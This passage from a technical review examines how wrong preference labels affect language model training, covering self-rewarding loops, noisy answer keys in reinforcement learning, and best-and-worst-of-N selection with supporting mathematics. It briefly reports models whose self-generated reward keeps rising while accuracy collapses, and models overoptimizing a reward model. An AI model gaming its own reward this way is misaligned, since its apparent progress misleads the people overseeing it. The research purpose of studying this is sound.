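The wrong labels in a fixed dataset stay the same however long training lasts, but in self-rewarding training, the model that learned from the first round's wrong labels also writes and scores the second round's responses. If the first round taught it to prefer a certain style, it will write more in that style and may score it higher. Implicit rewards tie the scores directly to earlier training, because a response scores well when training has made it more likely. The labels in the next round can then reinforce the mistaken preference.

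Wang, He and colleagues (2024) propose a correction for this problem in *CREAM*, and also ran the loop without any correction for comparison. They fine-tuned two Llama models of roughly 7 billion parameters on about 3,400 human-written examples. Each model then wrote five responses to each prompt, ranked them by implicit reward, and trained on the best and worst with DPO. The 21,000 prompts, divided among the rounds, came mostly from five sets of questions with known answers, covering science, social situations and school maths. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out questions from the same sets. In a parallel run, a separate reward model scored the responses with help from the known answers.

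| Average accuracy | Llama-2, own labels | Llama-2, outside labels | Llama-3, own labels | Llama-3, outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning (M1) | 49.35% | 49.35% | 80.24% | 80.24% |
| After one round (M2) | 48.00% | 58.86% | 80.99% | 83.09% |
| After two rounds (M3) | 40.08% | 59.35% | 80.71% | 82.12% |

Llama-2 lost more than nine points over two rounds with its own labels and gained ten with outside ones. Both runs used the same prompts and number of rounds, so label quality most likely explains the difference.

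Llama-3's small dip in the second round is weaker evidence that wrong labels harm the model. The run with outside labels dipped more, mainly on the maths problems, so something other than label errors may have contributed. The longer run is stronger evidence. With its own labels, Llama-3 fell to 79.32% after three rounds, 75.55% after four and 68.59% after five, about 12 points below where it began. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to bias that accumulates in the model's scoring, but they give no five-round run with outside labels for comparison.

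The labels were probably poor from the start. In the first round, the models had only learned to imitate example answers, so their implicit rewards measured how much that training had changed each response's probability. Chen and colleagues used implicit rewards successfully, but they began with models that had already learned from outside preference data. Llama-3's rankings also changed a lot between rounds. M1 and M2 picked the same best and worst of five responses for 3% of prompts, while two random rankings would agree on both 5% of the time. Using a prompted judge instead did no better, and performance began falling in the first round.

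Yuan and colleagues' much larger Llama 2 70B, which had already learned from human rankings how to judge responses, improved at both answering and judging. The same loop can therefore give the next round better or worse labels, depending on whether the current round improves or worsens the model's scoring.

### How much noise reasoning models tolerate

The most recent evidence on noise comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In these studies, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program compares them with an answer key, and training makes the matching answers more likely. The studies don't use preference pairs, and label noise here means wrong entries in the key.

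Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that models learn less from wrong answers than from correct ones. Some earlier studies had reported almost no difference, even when every answer was wrong. Zhu and Kang checked the data behind one such result and removed 16.4% of it, mostly because answers marked as wrong were in fact right. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in maths, on 12,769 problems whose listed answers really were wrong. Accuracy was 8.5% to 10% lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than when the model was rewarded only for putting its final answer in the required box. Smaller amounts of noise did less damage, but accuracy still fell by 1.5% with 10% of the answers wrong and kept falling as the share rose.

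Real mistakes caused similar harm. Of 600 sampled exercises on turning questions into database queries, 62% had errors. Correcting these errors raised the accuracy of the trained models by 5.7% to 12.1%.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer and got more hopeful results. In most of their settings, having up to 30% of the answers wrong made little difference. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science even with 70% wrong. Llama models got worse in those subjects once 50% were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles. In maths, Llama's score on the training problems rose almost equally fast however many answers were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising the answers. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier training. After they trained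 a small Llama model on 52 billion more tokens of maths text and then on worked examples with full reasoning, it could learn even with 70% of the answers wrong.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Rahman and colleagues mainly ask whether a model still improves, while Zhu and Kang ask how far it falls short of one trained on correct answers. A model can improve and still fall short, and a loss of 1.5% could be described as "little difference".

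Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, offer a way to explain why tolerance varies. Early in training, their model improved on problems with wrong keys almost as fast as on the others, because what it learned from the correct ones carried over. Later the two groups drew apart. They derive a critical share of wrong answers, below which the correct answer keeps gaining on the wrong one during this early phase:

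$$\rho_c=\frac{\gamma\,G_c}{\gamma\,G_c+G_n}$$

Here $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average strengths of the training signal from correct and wrong entries, and $\gamma$ measures how much learning from a correct entry helps on a problem whose entry is wrong. If the two signals are equally strong, the critical share is 50% when $\gamma$ is 1 and 20% when $\gamma$ is 0.25. A model that already knows a subject well presumably has a higher $\gamma$ there, which would fit Rahman and colleagues' results. The formula also suggests that short training runs will make models look more tolerant of wrong entries than long runs will.

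Yang, Zhu and colleagues also distinguish wrong answers that the model sometimes produces from those it never does. Training reinforces the first kind, which they call active. The second kind only wastes data, because no response earns a reward, but this still reduces the gain from training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 24.8% on six maths benchmarks before training, 44.5% after training with 10% of such entries, and 36.1% with 50%. This distinction can't explain the dispute between the other two studies, since both used wrong answers that a model had produced. It is also hard to reconcile with Zhu and Kang's finding that training on random numbers as answers, which a model should rarely produce, left the model worse than before.

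*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) removed the answer key altogether. The model earned rewards based on its own outputs, for example by giving the answer that most of its attempts agreed on. For a while this worked about as well as training on correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. This happened with all five kinds of self-generated reward the study tested, and even the most stable settings it found collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

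Their explanation uses the same solution to the reinforcement learning problem that underlies DPO. Suppose the majority answer has probability $p$ and earns a reward of 1, while every other answer earns 0. If training ran all the way to the optimum, the new probability would be

$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40% probability rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training steps are smaller but go in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using its confidence as the reward, it stayed right or stayed wrong on 22 of them and became more confident. Of the other three, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

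*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) shows that a large enough bonus for rare answers can stop the collapse. The bonus keeps more correct answers among the model's attempts, but it can't turn a wrong majority into a right one, and in the paper's main test it lowered the accuracy of single attempts.

Self-rewarding training on preference pairs is probably closer to He and colleagues' experiments than to training on a fixed answer key, because the source of the labels changes along with the model. This is only an analogy, since He and colleagues exclude general self-rewarding methods from their analysis. Preference pairs also look more vulnerable to wrong labels in one respect. A wrong entry in an answer key has no direct effect if the model never produces that answer, but the model has already written both responses in a self-made pair, so a wrong label always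 gives DPO a worse response to reinforce.

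## Why the best and worst of several responses are more reliably ordered

A judge puts two responses in the wrong order only when the errors in its scores differ by more than the scores do. If one response scores 7.0 and a better one scores 6.8, the errors differ by more than 0.2 points, which is common. If the scores are 9 and 5, the errors would have to differ by more than 4 points for the order to be wrong. Repeated scores from Yagubyan's judges had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The difference between two such errors would have a standard deviation of about 0.85, so it would almost never exceed 4 by chance alone.

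The judge is therefore more likely to order two responses correctly when the gap between their scores is wide, and an easy way to get a wide gap is to pair the highest-scored of several responses with the lowest-scored. The developer then relies on the judge only for the comparison it's least likely to get wrong, although the judge itself is no more accurate.

However, a response may have the top score partly because the judge happened to overrate it, and a larger pool gives more chances for such an error. A larger N therefore widens the gap between the highest and lowest scores, but some of the increase comes from judging errors. Determining which effect is larger takes a little mathematics.

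### A model with normal errors

Suppose a language model writes many responses to one prompt. Measure their true quality $q$ on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Without systematic error, the earlier formula for a score reduces to

$$\text{score}=q+e$$

Assume both parts are normally distributed and that the random error $e$ has standard deviation $s$ and is independent of the response's quality and of the other responses' errors. When $s$ is 1, the errors vary as much as the quality does.

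When $s=1$, the difference in quality between two random responses has the same distribution as the difference in their errors. The scores put the responses in the wrong order only if these two differences have opposite signs and the error difference is larger in size. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, so a random pair is ordered correctly 75% of the time. For other values of $s$, the probability is $1-\arctan(s)/\pi$.

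For a pool of $N$ responses, one needs to know how far apart the extremes tend to be. Let $R$ be the expected range of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, meaning the average distance between the largest and the smallest. John D. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the formula

$$R=2N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

where $\phi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw falls below $x$. Any of the $N$ draws can be the largest, and the other $N-1$ must then fall below it, so $N\phi(x)\Phi(x)^{N-1}$ is the probability density of the largest draw. The integral, with the factor $N$, gives its expected value. Doubling that gives the range, because the smallest draw mirrors the largest. Factories use the same number to monitor production, and the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of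 Control Charts* lists it for pools of up to 25. Scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+s^2}$, so the average gap between the highest and lowest score is $R\sqrt{1+s^2}$.

Only a share $1/(1+s^2)$ of the variance in scores comes from quality, so a response with score $c$ has an expected quality of $c/(1+s^2)$. Its actual quality varies around that value with variance $s^2/(1+s^2)$. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives the equivalent formulas for citation counts as a noisy measure of a paper's worth.

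If two responses have a score gap $G$, the difference in their quality has mean $G/(1+s^2)$ and variance $2s^2/(1+s^2)$. The label is right when this difference is positive, which has probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{G}{s\sqrt{2(1+s^2)}}\right)$$

It makes no difference that the two responses came from the top and bottom of a pool. Once a response's own score is known, the other scores contain no further information about its quality. Setting $G$ to its average value, $R\sqrt{1+s^2}$, leaves

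$$P(\text{right order})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{R}{s\sqrt2}\right)$$

The table gives the results for $s=1$ and for a much noisier judge with $s=3.5$:

| Responses (N) | Expected range R | s = 1, at the average gap | s = 1, averaged over all gaps | s = 3.5, averaged over all gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.128 | 79% | 75% | 59% |
| 4 | 2.059 | 93% | 89% | 66% |
| 8 | 2.847 | 98% | 96% | 71% |
| 16 | 3.532 | 99% | 99% | 76% |

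Accuracy at the average gap slightly overstates the average accuracy, because the gap varies between prompts and narrower gaps lose more accuracy than wider gaps gain. The averaged columns include this effect, and for $N=2$ they match the exact value for a random pair.

At least in this model, luck at the extremes doesn't cancel the benefit of a wider gap. With $s=1$, going from two responses to eight reduces the share of wrong labels from 25% to about 4%. Each doubling of the pool from 2 to 16 adds less to $R$ than the one before (0.93, then 0.79, then 0.69), but doubles the compute needed to write and score the responses.

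The last column may be closer to what happens with similar responses. In this model, the correlation between score and quality is $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$. Landesberg found a correlation of 0.27 for GPT-5 on responses to the same prompt, which corresponds to $s$ of about 3.5. This estimate of $s$ may be too high, since some of the disagreement could come from errors in the reference ratings. But if it's right, choosing the best and worst of eight responses leaves more than a quarter of the labels wrong, and choosing from 100 responses would leave about 16% wrong.

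### How well the model fits

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, measured how accuracy depends on the gap between two responses' scores. They sampled eight responses per prompt from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and scored them by implicit reward. They counted an ordering as correct if it matched that of PairRM, a separate reward model. The implicit reward correctly ordered the two responses with the closest scores 55.0% of the time, and the two with the widest gap 63.1% of the time.

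Pairs with wider gaps were ordered more reliably, as expected, but 63% is far below the 96% in the table. With eight responses, the model gives a figure that low only if the errors are about six times as large as the variation in quality. Even then the fit is rough, because the model predicts that the closest pairs would be ordered correctly barely more than half the time. PairRM also makes mistakes, so these percentages measure agreement between two imperfect scorers.

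Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested similar formulas on a different kind of selection. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite its own instructions, producing four candidates at a time, and scored each candidate by its accuracy on a small set of questions. They then measured how much of the winner's advantage over the other candidates remained on fresh questions. With small question sets, this share was often tiny. The normal model predicted it with an average error of 0.064, where a share of 1 means the whole advantage was real. Using the actual distribution of quality instead of a normal one reduced the error to 0.034. The normal model overestimated the share when a few rewrites were disastrous, because quality then didn't follow a bell curve.

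Research on training reward models also provides indirect support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models choosing a response as picking from independent normal draws using noisy comparisons. The paper's formula for the average gain in quality explained 97% to 99% of the variation in its experiments. In that analysis, however, the gain stops growing once selection becomes too strong for the amount of data used to train the reward model. In the simpler model above, by contrast, label accuracy approaches 100% as $N$ grows, whatever the value of $s$.

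That last prediction is the least believable because it requires errors to stay normally distributed and unrelated to quality even among the most extreme scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that if independent noise of this kind were the only problem, true quality would keep rising with the score. In their experiments, it eventually fell. Rare large errors or a bias toward some feature such as length could cause this. The table is best read as describing modestly sized pools with purely random error.

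The model also leaves out ties, but they should matter less for the best and worst responses than for a random pair. If three of eight responses share the top score, all three still outscore the response at the bottom.

### The top score is still too high

Choosing the highest- and lowest-scored responses makes their order more reliable, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate. With $N=8$ and $s=1$, the largest of eight standard normal draws averages 1.42, which is half of $R$. Multiplying by the standard deviation of the scores, 1.41, gives an average top score of about 2.0. On average, about 1.0 of this is how much better the chosen response is than a typical one, and the other 1.0 is error in its favour. A perfect judge would pick a response that was on average 1.42 better than a typical one.

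Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The errors are zero on average over all eight responses, but not for the response that came out on top, because being overrated is one way to get there. In Hu and Tang's formula, rewritten for this model, the expected overestimate is

$$\frac{R}{2}\cdot\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

The gap between the top-scoring response's score and its quality grows with the size of the pool and the noise. For the noisier judge with $s=3.5$, the top score of eight averages 5.2, while the quality of the response that received it averages only 0.4.

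Selection also exaggerates the lowest score, in the opposite direction. When $s=1$, the lowest score averages −2.0, while the quality of that response averages −1.0. The score gap of 4.0 is twice the real difference of 2.0, but the response labeled better is still better on average, and DPO uses only the order.

Errors in the same scores do more harm in other uses. A developer who keeps every response that scores above some threshold will keep many whose true quality is below it. Judging progress by the scores of selected outputs is also risky. Hu and Tang examined this in rewriting loops that kept a new instruction if it scored better than the current one. In a pre-registered test, the final instruction's score exceeded its accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the loop used 16 questions for selection, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. An inflated score can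 make such a loop replace an instruction with one that is no better, whereas a preference pair only requires the winner to be better than the loser.

### The West-of-N algorithm

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, turned best-and-worst selection into a method for improving reward models. The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". Their algorithm needs some labelled preference pairs, a set of unlabelled prompts, and the language model that the reward model will later help to train:

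1. Train a base preference model on the labelled pairs. Given a prompt and two responses, it estimates the probability that the first is better.
2. For each unlabelled prompt, sample $N$ responses from the language model.
3. Find the two responses for which the base model is most confident that one beats the other. Mark the favourite as chosen and the other as rejected.
4. Optionally, drop pairs with low confidence or with responses that the language model was very unlikely to write.
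5. Train a new reward model on the original pairs and the new ones together.

If the base model scores each response separately, step 3 selects the responses with the highest and lowest scores, because confidence rises with the score gap under the Bradley-Terry model.

Pace and colleagues mostly used a base model that compares two responses directly, because such models can be more accurate than ones that score responses separately. With $N=64$, comparing every pair would take 2,016 comparisons per prompt, so they ran a knockout tournament, which takes 94. The model compares the 64 responses in 32 random pairs, then compares winners with winners and losers with losers until one overall winner and one overall loser remain. The tournament finds the true best and worst responses if the model's preferences are consistent with a single ranking, but one inconsistent comparison can eliminate the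 best response early.

Unlike self-rewarding training, the method uses the new pairs to train a reward model rather than the language model itself. It selects pairs by the same rule that Yuan and colleagues used for DPO, and label accuracy depends on that rule in the same way.

### What the theorem guarantees

Pace and colleagues also prove a guarantee that doesn't assume normal errors. Let $P^*(y\succ y')$ be the true probability that $y$ is preferred to $y'$, and let $P_\theta(y\succ y')$ be the base model's estimate. Assume that the estimate is never off by more than some amount $\delta$, for any pair of responses to any prompt. Theorem 4.1 of their paper then states that, for the best response $y_b$ and the worst response $y_w$ in the pool,

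$$\lim_{N\to\infty}P^*(y_b\succ y_w)\ \ge\ 1-2\delta$$

For example, if the base model is always within 5 percentage points of the truth, at least 90% of the labels will be right once the pool is large enough.

The proof compares the selected pair with an arbitrary pair $(y,y')$:

$$P^*(y_b\succ y_w)\ \ge\ P_\theta(y_b\succ y_w)-\delta\ \ge\ P_\theta(y\succ y')-\delta\ \ge\ P^*(y\succ y')-2\delta$$

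The left-hand inequality holds because the base model can overestimate the selected pair by at most $\delta$. The middle one holds because the algorithm selected the pair with the highest estimate. This requires the pool to contain the other pair or one with an estimate at least as high, which is guaranteed only in the limit of a large pool. The right-hand inequality holds because the base model can underestimate the other pair by at most $\delta$. The result holds for every pair, including the one with the strongest true preference. If that preference is certain, $P^*(y\succ y')$ is 1 and the theorem follows.

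The argument is also useful for small pools, because the left-hand inequality is true for any $N$. If the base model is 92% confident in a pair and $\delta$ is 0.05, the true probability is at least 87%. Adding responses to a pool never lowers the highest confidence in it, so this lower bound never gets worse as the pool grows. Pace and colleagues also found in their experiments that label accuracy rose with $N$.

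### Two demanding assumptions

The limit on the base model's error must hold for every pair of responses, however unusual, which is a much stronger requirement than accuracy on average. Suppose people prefer one response to another 90% of the time, but the base model gives it only a 10% chance. Because of this single pair, $\delta$ must be at least 0.8, and the guarantee $1-2\delta$ becomes negative. Pace and colleagues' base models agreed with 67% to 73% of held-out human labels. This agreement rate is little help in estimating $\delta$, because human disagreement accounts for some of the misses and the worst error can't be determined from an average.

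Rare errors also matter more as the pool grows, which is when the theorem is meant to apply. If one response in every thousand is terrible but gets top marks from the judge, such a response will appear in 0.8% of pools of eight and 6.2% of pools of 64, and it will usually be chosen. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses choosing the top-scored response when the scorer's error is small only on average. Its bound on the loss in quality contains a term proportional to $\sqrt{N}$ times the scorer's typical error, and it constructs cases in which the loss does grow at about this rate. Under this weaker and more realistic assumption about the scorer's error, a larger pool can make the chosen response worse.

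The proof's last step also assumes that there is a pair whose true preference is certain, or that there are pairs arbitrarily close to certain. The theorem doesn't state this assumption. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no finite difference in reward makes a preference certain. If the strongest true preference among all possible responses were 95%, the guarantee with $\delta=0.05$ would be 85% instead of 90%.

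The assumption is defensible, but satisfying it might require a developer to sample an astronomical number of responses. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, including gibberish, and practically everyone prefers a good answer to gibberish. But a capable model asked for tips on smartphone photos will probably write 64 competent lists. For a real pool, the proof shows only that the selected pair's true preference is within $2\delta$ of the strongest one available. If people would prefer the best list to the worst only 70% of the time, no selection rule could find a pair in that pool with a stronger preference, and with $\delta=0.05$ the proof guarantees at least 60%.

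### What else a larger pool changes

Even if the judge never made a mistake, $N$ would affect what a model learns from the pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies this case. A larger pool strengthens the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, so a reward model needs fewer pairs to learn the right order, but the data also contain fewer comparisons between middling responses. With eight responses, the best one comes from the lower half of the quality range only once in 256 prompts.

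Pukdee and colleagues tested the trade-off by training reward models on responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. About 2,000 pairs from pools of 16 worked as well as about 8,000 ordinary pairs but required twice as many generated responses. Ordinary pairs eventually overtook those from larger pools on artificial data, leading pools of eight by up to 10 percentage points in accuracy, but not on the real prompts. When a larger $N$ leads to a better reward model, cleaner labels may therefore be only part of the reason.

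## Experiments with best-and-worst selection

Best-and-worst selection strengthens the contrast within pairs as well as reducing label errors, so better results than random pairs don't prove that noise was the problem. Showing that requires checking the labels themselves, or running an experiment that changes the contrast while keeping the error rate the same. The choice of scorer also matters, because most of these experiments used a strong outside judge, which probably makes fewer mistakes than a model grading its own work.

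### Reward models that learn from their predecessors' labels

Pace and colleagues were the first to test the noise explanation directly, using reward models for summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the base preference model, or labeller, on half of a set of human-labelled pairs, and ran best-and-worst selection with $N=64$ on the posts in the other half. They then trained a new reward model on equal amounts of human-labelled and machine-labelled data. All the models were versions of T5-XXL, an old Google model with 11 billion parameters.

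| Training data | Agreement with human labels | Agreement on clear-cut pairs | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| Plus random pairs | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| Plus best against random | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| Plus best against worst | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

Each reward model selected the summary it scored highest out of 64 new ones, and a separate preference model compared that summary with an ordinary one to calculate the win rate.

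Training on randomly chosen machine-labelled pairs made the reward model slightly worse, while training on best-and-worst pairs improved it on every measure. The same language model wrote the summaries in both cases, so training on that model's writing can't explain the difference.

Some of the gain probably came from imitating a better model. The labeller, which compared summaries directly, agreed with 72.5% of the human labels, and the new reward model only matched that rate. But training on random pairs allowed the same imitation and didn't help.

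The best-against-random pairs fit the noise explanation less well. In the normal model with $s=1$, the top-scored of 64 responses is better than a random one about 91% of the time, compared with 75% label accuracy for random pairs. The labels should therefore have been cleaner than for random pairs, yet the resulting reward model matched human preferences least often. It did get better at finding excellent summaries. Perhaps it learned little about telling mediocre summaries from bad ones, because its training pairs rarely included the worst ones. The accuracies are close enough that chance could also have contributed.

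Pace and colleagues also checked the labels, using GPT-4 as the judge. Label accuracy rose with $N$ and eventually exceeded that of human-labelled pairs on which people had been confident. The reward models also improved with $N$, from below the baseline at $N=2$ to well above it at $N=64$. This is good evidence that best-and-worst selection reduces noise, although GPT-4 may share some of the labeller's biases. However, the contrast within pairs also grew with $N$, so we can't tell how much of the reward models' improvement came from cleaner labels.

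Keeping only the pairs about which the labeller was most confident helped further. Earlier researchers had found that such filtering does harm when people supply the labels. Pace and colleagues suggest that human labels on close pairs are still informative because people know things about quality that the labeller doesn't, whereas a machine-made label on a close pair is just the labeller's guess.

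The method also improved results less on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, where the labeller agreed with only 66.9% of human labels, than on the Reddit summaries, as one would expect if wrong labels were limiting its gains.

The responses in these experiments came from the model that the reward model would later train, but the labeller had learned from human preferences. Pace and colleagues also tried repeating the procedure, with each new reward model labelling data for the next. The gain in agreement with human labels shrank, but the reward models kept getting better at choosing top summaries.

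### The best and worst of thirty

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested the selection rule on a language model trained with DPO. Thirty open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered about 60,000 prompts, and a large Qwen 3 model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers then used different rules to pick pairs of these answers and trained Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the pairs. Neither the answers nor the scores were self-generated, since both came from other models.

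The table shows Tülu 3's gains on four benchmarks, in points out of 100. IFEval tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, such as a word limit, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The middle row is for double Thompson sampling, a rule for finding two responses that are both likely to be among the best.

| Pairs | Average score gap | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean |
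|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | +2.4 | +2.8 | +5.6 | +7.7 | +4.6 |
| Two likely winners | 0.27 | +1.1 | +3.4 | +1.3 | +3.7 | +2.3 |
| Best and worst | 3.32 | +2.2 | −1.6 | +15.0 | +28.9 | +11.1 |

Best-and-worst pairs more than doubled the mean gain from random pairs, but the whole advantage comes from TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. On GSM8K they did no better than random pairs, and on IFEval training on them made the model worse. Without AlpacaEval 2, the mean gains would be 5.2 points for best-and-worst pairs and 3.6 for random ones.

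Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other sets of prompts, one of which included the original set. Best-and-worst pairs again did much better on TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. On IFEval and GSM8K, they did better with some prompt sets and worse with others, so the earlier loss on IFEval may have been partly chance. The lack of a consistent gain on GSM8K seems more informative, as preference tuning may do little to improve school maths whichever pairs are used.

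Double Thompson sampling produced better chosen responses than random pairs did, with an average score of 4.86 compared with 4.52, but it yielded half the gain. It nearly always paired two strong responses. Melikidze and colleagues say that wider gaps give a less noisy signal than such close comparisons, which is plausible, but they didn't measure how many labels were wrong under each rule.

Changing the training method gives some reason to doubt that noise explains most of the advantage of best-and-worst pairs. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, random pairs gained 16.6 points and best-and-worst pairs 14.8. The difference of 1.8 points is about as large as the variation between repeated SimPO runs, so it's safer to call this a tie. But the pairs and labels were the same as before, and if wrong labels had been the main problem with the random pairs, one would expect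 them to reduce the gain here too. With IPO, another alternative to DPO, best-and-worst pairs were ahead again, by 15.1 points to 12.3.

The noise explanation could still be correct despite this result. The DPO runs went through the data three times and the SimPO runs only once, so the DPO models had more chances to memorise wrong labels. The two losses may also differ in how well they tolerate noise. Still, the size of the advantage depends on more than the flip rate.

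The gain also depends on which models wrote the responses. Melikidze and colleagues varied the pool of models for one of their own selection rules, which looks for extremes with less computation. The mean gain was 11.2 points with all 30 models and 9.0 with only the five largest and five smallest. With the 15 largest it was just 1.7, perhaps because a pool of strong answers lacks a response bad enough to learn from.

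That is a concern for self-rewarding training, where one model writes the whole pool, because eight answers from the same model probably differ much less than answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a 671-billion-parameter one. The 11.1-point gain is therefore weak evidence of how much a model would gain from choosing among its own responses.

### Finding the extremes without scoring everything

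In this experiment, the judge had to score all 30 responses to each prompt to find the best and worst. Melikidze and colleagues developed two methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, that need only two judge scores per prompt. Both use a predictor that takes little compute to guess which responses are the best and worst.

The predictor consists of 20 small networks that take their input from an existing reward model. Each network estimates the reward of every response. Their average is the prediction $r$, and their standard deviation $\sigma$ shows how uncertain it is. This gives each response a range:

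$$\underline r=r-\beta\sigma,\qquad \overline r=r+\beta\sigma$$

Here $\beta$ sets the width of the range and has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in DPO. Suppose the ranges for four responses are as follows:

| Response | Prediction | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| B | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| C | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| D | −0.8 | −1.6 | 0.0 |

DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that the ranges allow, $\overline r(y)-\underline r(y')$. Here that pair is B and D, with a possible gap of 4.2, whereas the predictions alone would pair A with C. DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling) draws a random value from each response's range and takes the response with the highest value, then draws new values and takes the response with the lowest. It would often choose A and C but would sometimes include B or D.

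The judge then scores the two selected responses, and its scores determine which one is labelled as chosen. The predictor learns from the new label before the next batch of prompts. Both methods favour responses whose quality is uncertain, so the judge's scores also help correct the predictor where its estimates are least certain.

In the main comparison, DRTS gained 12.7 points and DeltaUCB 12.0, slightly more than full best-and-worst selection, but over five repeated runs they averaged 11.4 and 10.1. They therefore seem to roughly match best-and-worst selection while using a fifteenth as many judge scores. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, they also beat random selection with 60,000.

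The savings are smaller than they sound because someone still has to generate 30 responses per prompt, which took as much computing time in this project as scoring them. The predictor also relies on a reward model already trained on a large amount of preference data.

Separating selection from labelling also reduces label noise. In ordinary best-and-worst selection, the same scores select and label the pair, so a score that is too high by chance can get a response both selected and labelled as the better one. With DRTS and DeltaUCB, a predictor selects the pair and the judge then scores it afresh, so a response that the predictor overrated does not automatically get the better label. The average judge-score gap was 2.78 points for DRTS pairs and 3.32 for best-and-worst pairs, and selection should have inflated the DRTS figure less. Errors that the predictor has learned from the judge remain.

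### Pairs with a known order

The cleanest way to study contrast is to remove label noise. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by using a deliberately trivial measure of quality, the number of bold section headings in a response. Headings are easy to count, so no pair has the wrong label. Before training, their 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model used 5.9 headings per response.

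| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitating responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both | 6.1 |

Imitation made the model's responses more like the examples. With DPO, the model learned that more headings are better and turned nearly every word into a heading, going far beyond any response in the data. The more general hypothesis in the paper's title is that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it could already write something better than either.

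The experiment shows that contrast has a strong effect of its own. The contrast needn't be large, since one extra heading was enough when every pair differed in the same direction. A scorer's consistent bias toward some irrelevant feature could presumably have the same effect.

For a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer 50,000 prompts and trained it to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They always labeled the larger model's answer as better without scoring individual answers, although the smaller model's answer must sometimes have been better. This training raised the larger model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with all the labels reversed lowered the average from 63.9 to 63.2, and training the model to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. These changes are small, but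 the drop with reversed labels shows that the direction of the labels matters.

The gains were larger with Tülu 3. Geng and colleagues paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, again treating the larger model's answer as better. Training on these pairs raised Tülu 3's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which was labelled by GPT-4o and included answers from much stronger models, raised it to 63.0.

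They then asked GPT-4o to relabel the Qwen pairs. It agreed with the rule that bigger is better on 80.5% of them, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9, no better than before. This is nearly a direct test of how much label noise matters, because the responses stayed the same and about a fifth of the labels changed. If GPT-4o was mostly right where it disagreed, removing those errors brought no overall benefit. If it was often wrong, the two sets of labels may have been about equally noisy. Either way, a modest number of wrong labels didn't stop the model from learning, which fits the earlier experiments with deliberately flipped labels.

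### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Geng and colleagues analysed a simple mathematical model of this situation. A student classifies points $x$ as 0 or 1, and two teachers supply the labels. The student learns to prefer the better teacher's label $y_c$ to the worse teacher's label $y_r$, even on points where the better teacher is wrong. Each classifier is a vector, and it assigns a 1 when its inner product with $x$ is positive. The student's predicted probability of a 1 is the sigmoid of that inner product.

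The loss is $-\log p(y_c\mid x)+\log p(y_r\mid x)$. It resembles DPO's but lacks the factor that gives extra weight to pairs the model gets "wrong". Working out the gradient shows that each pair pushes the student in the direction

$$(y_c-y_r)\,x$$

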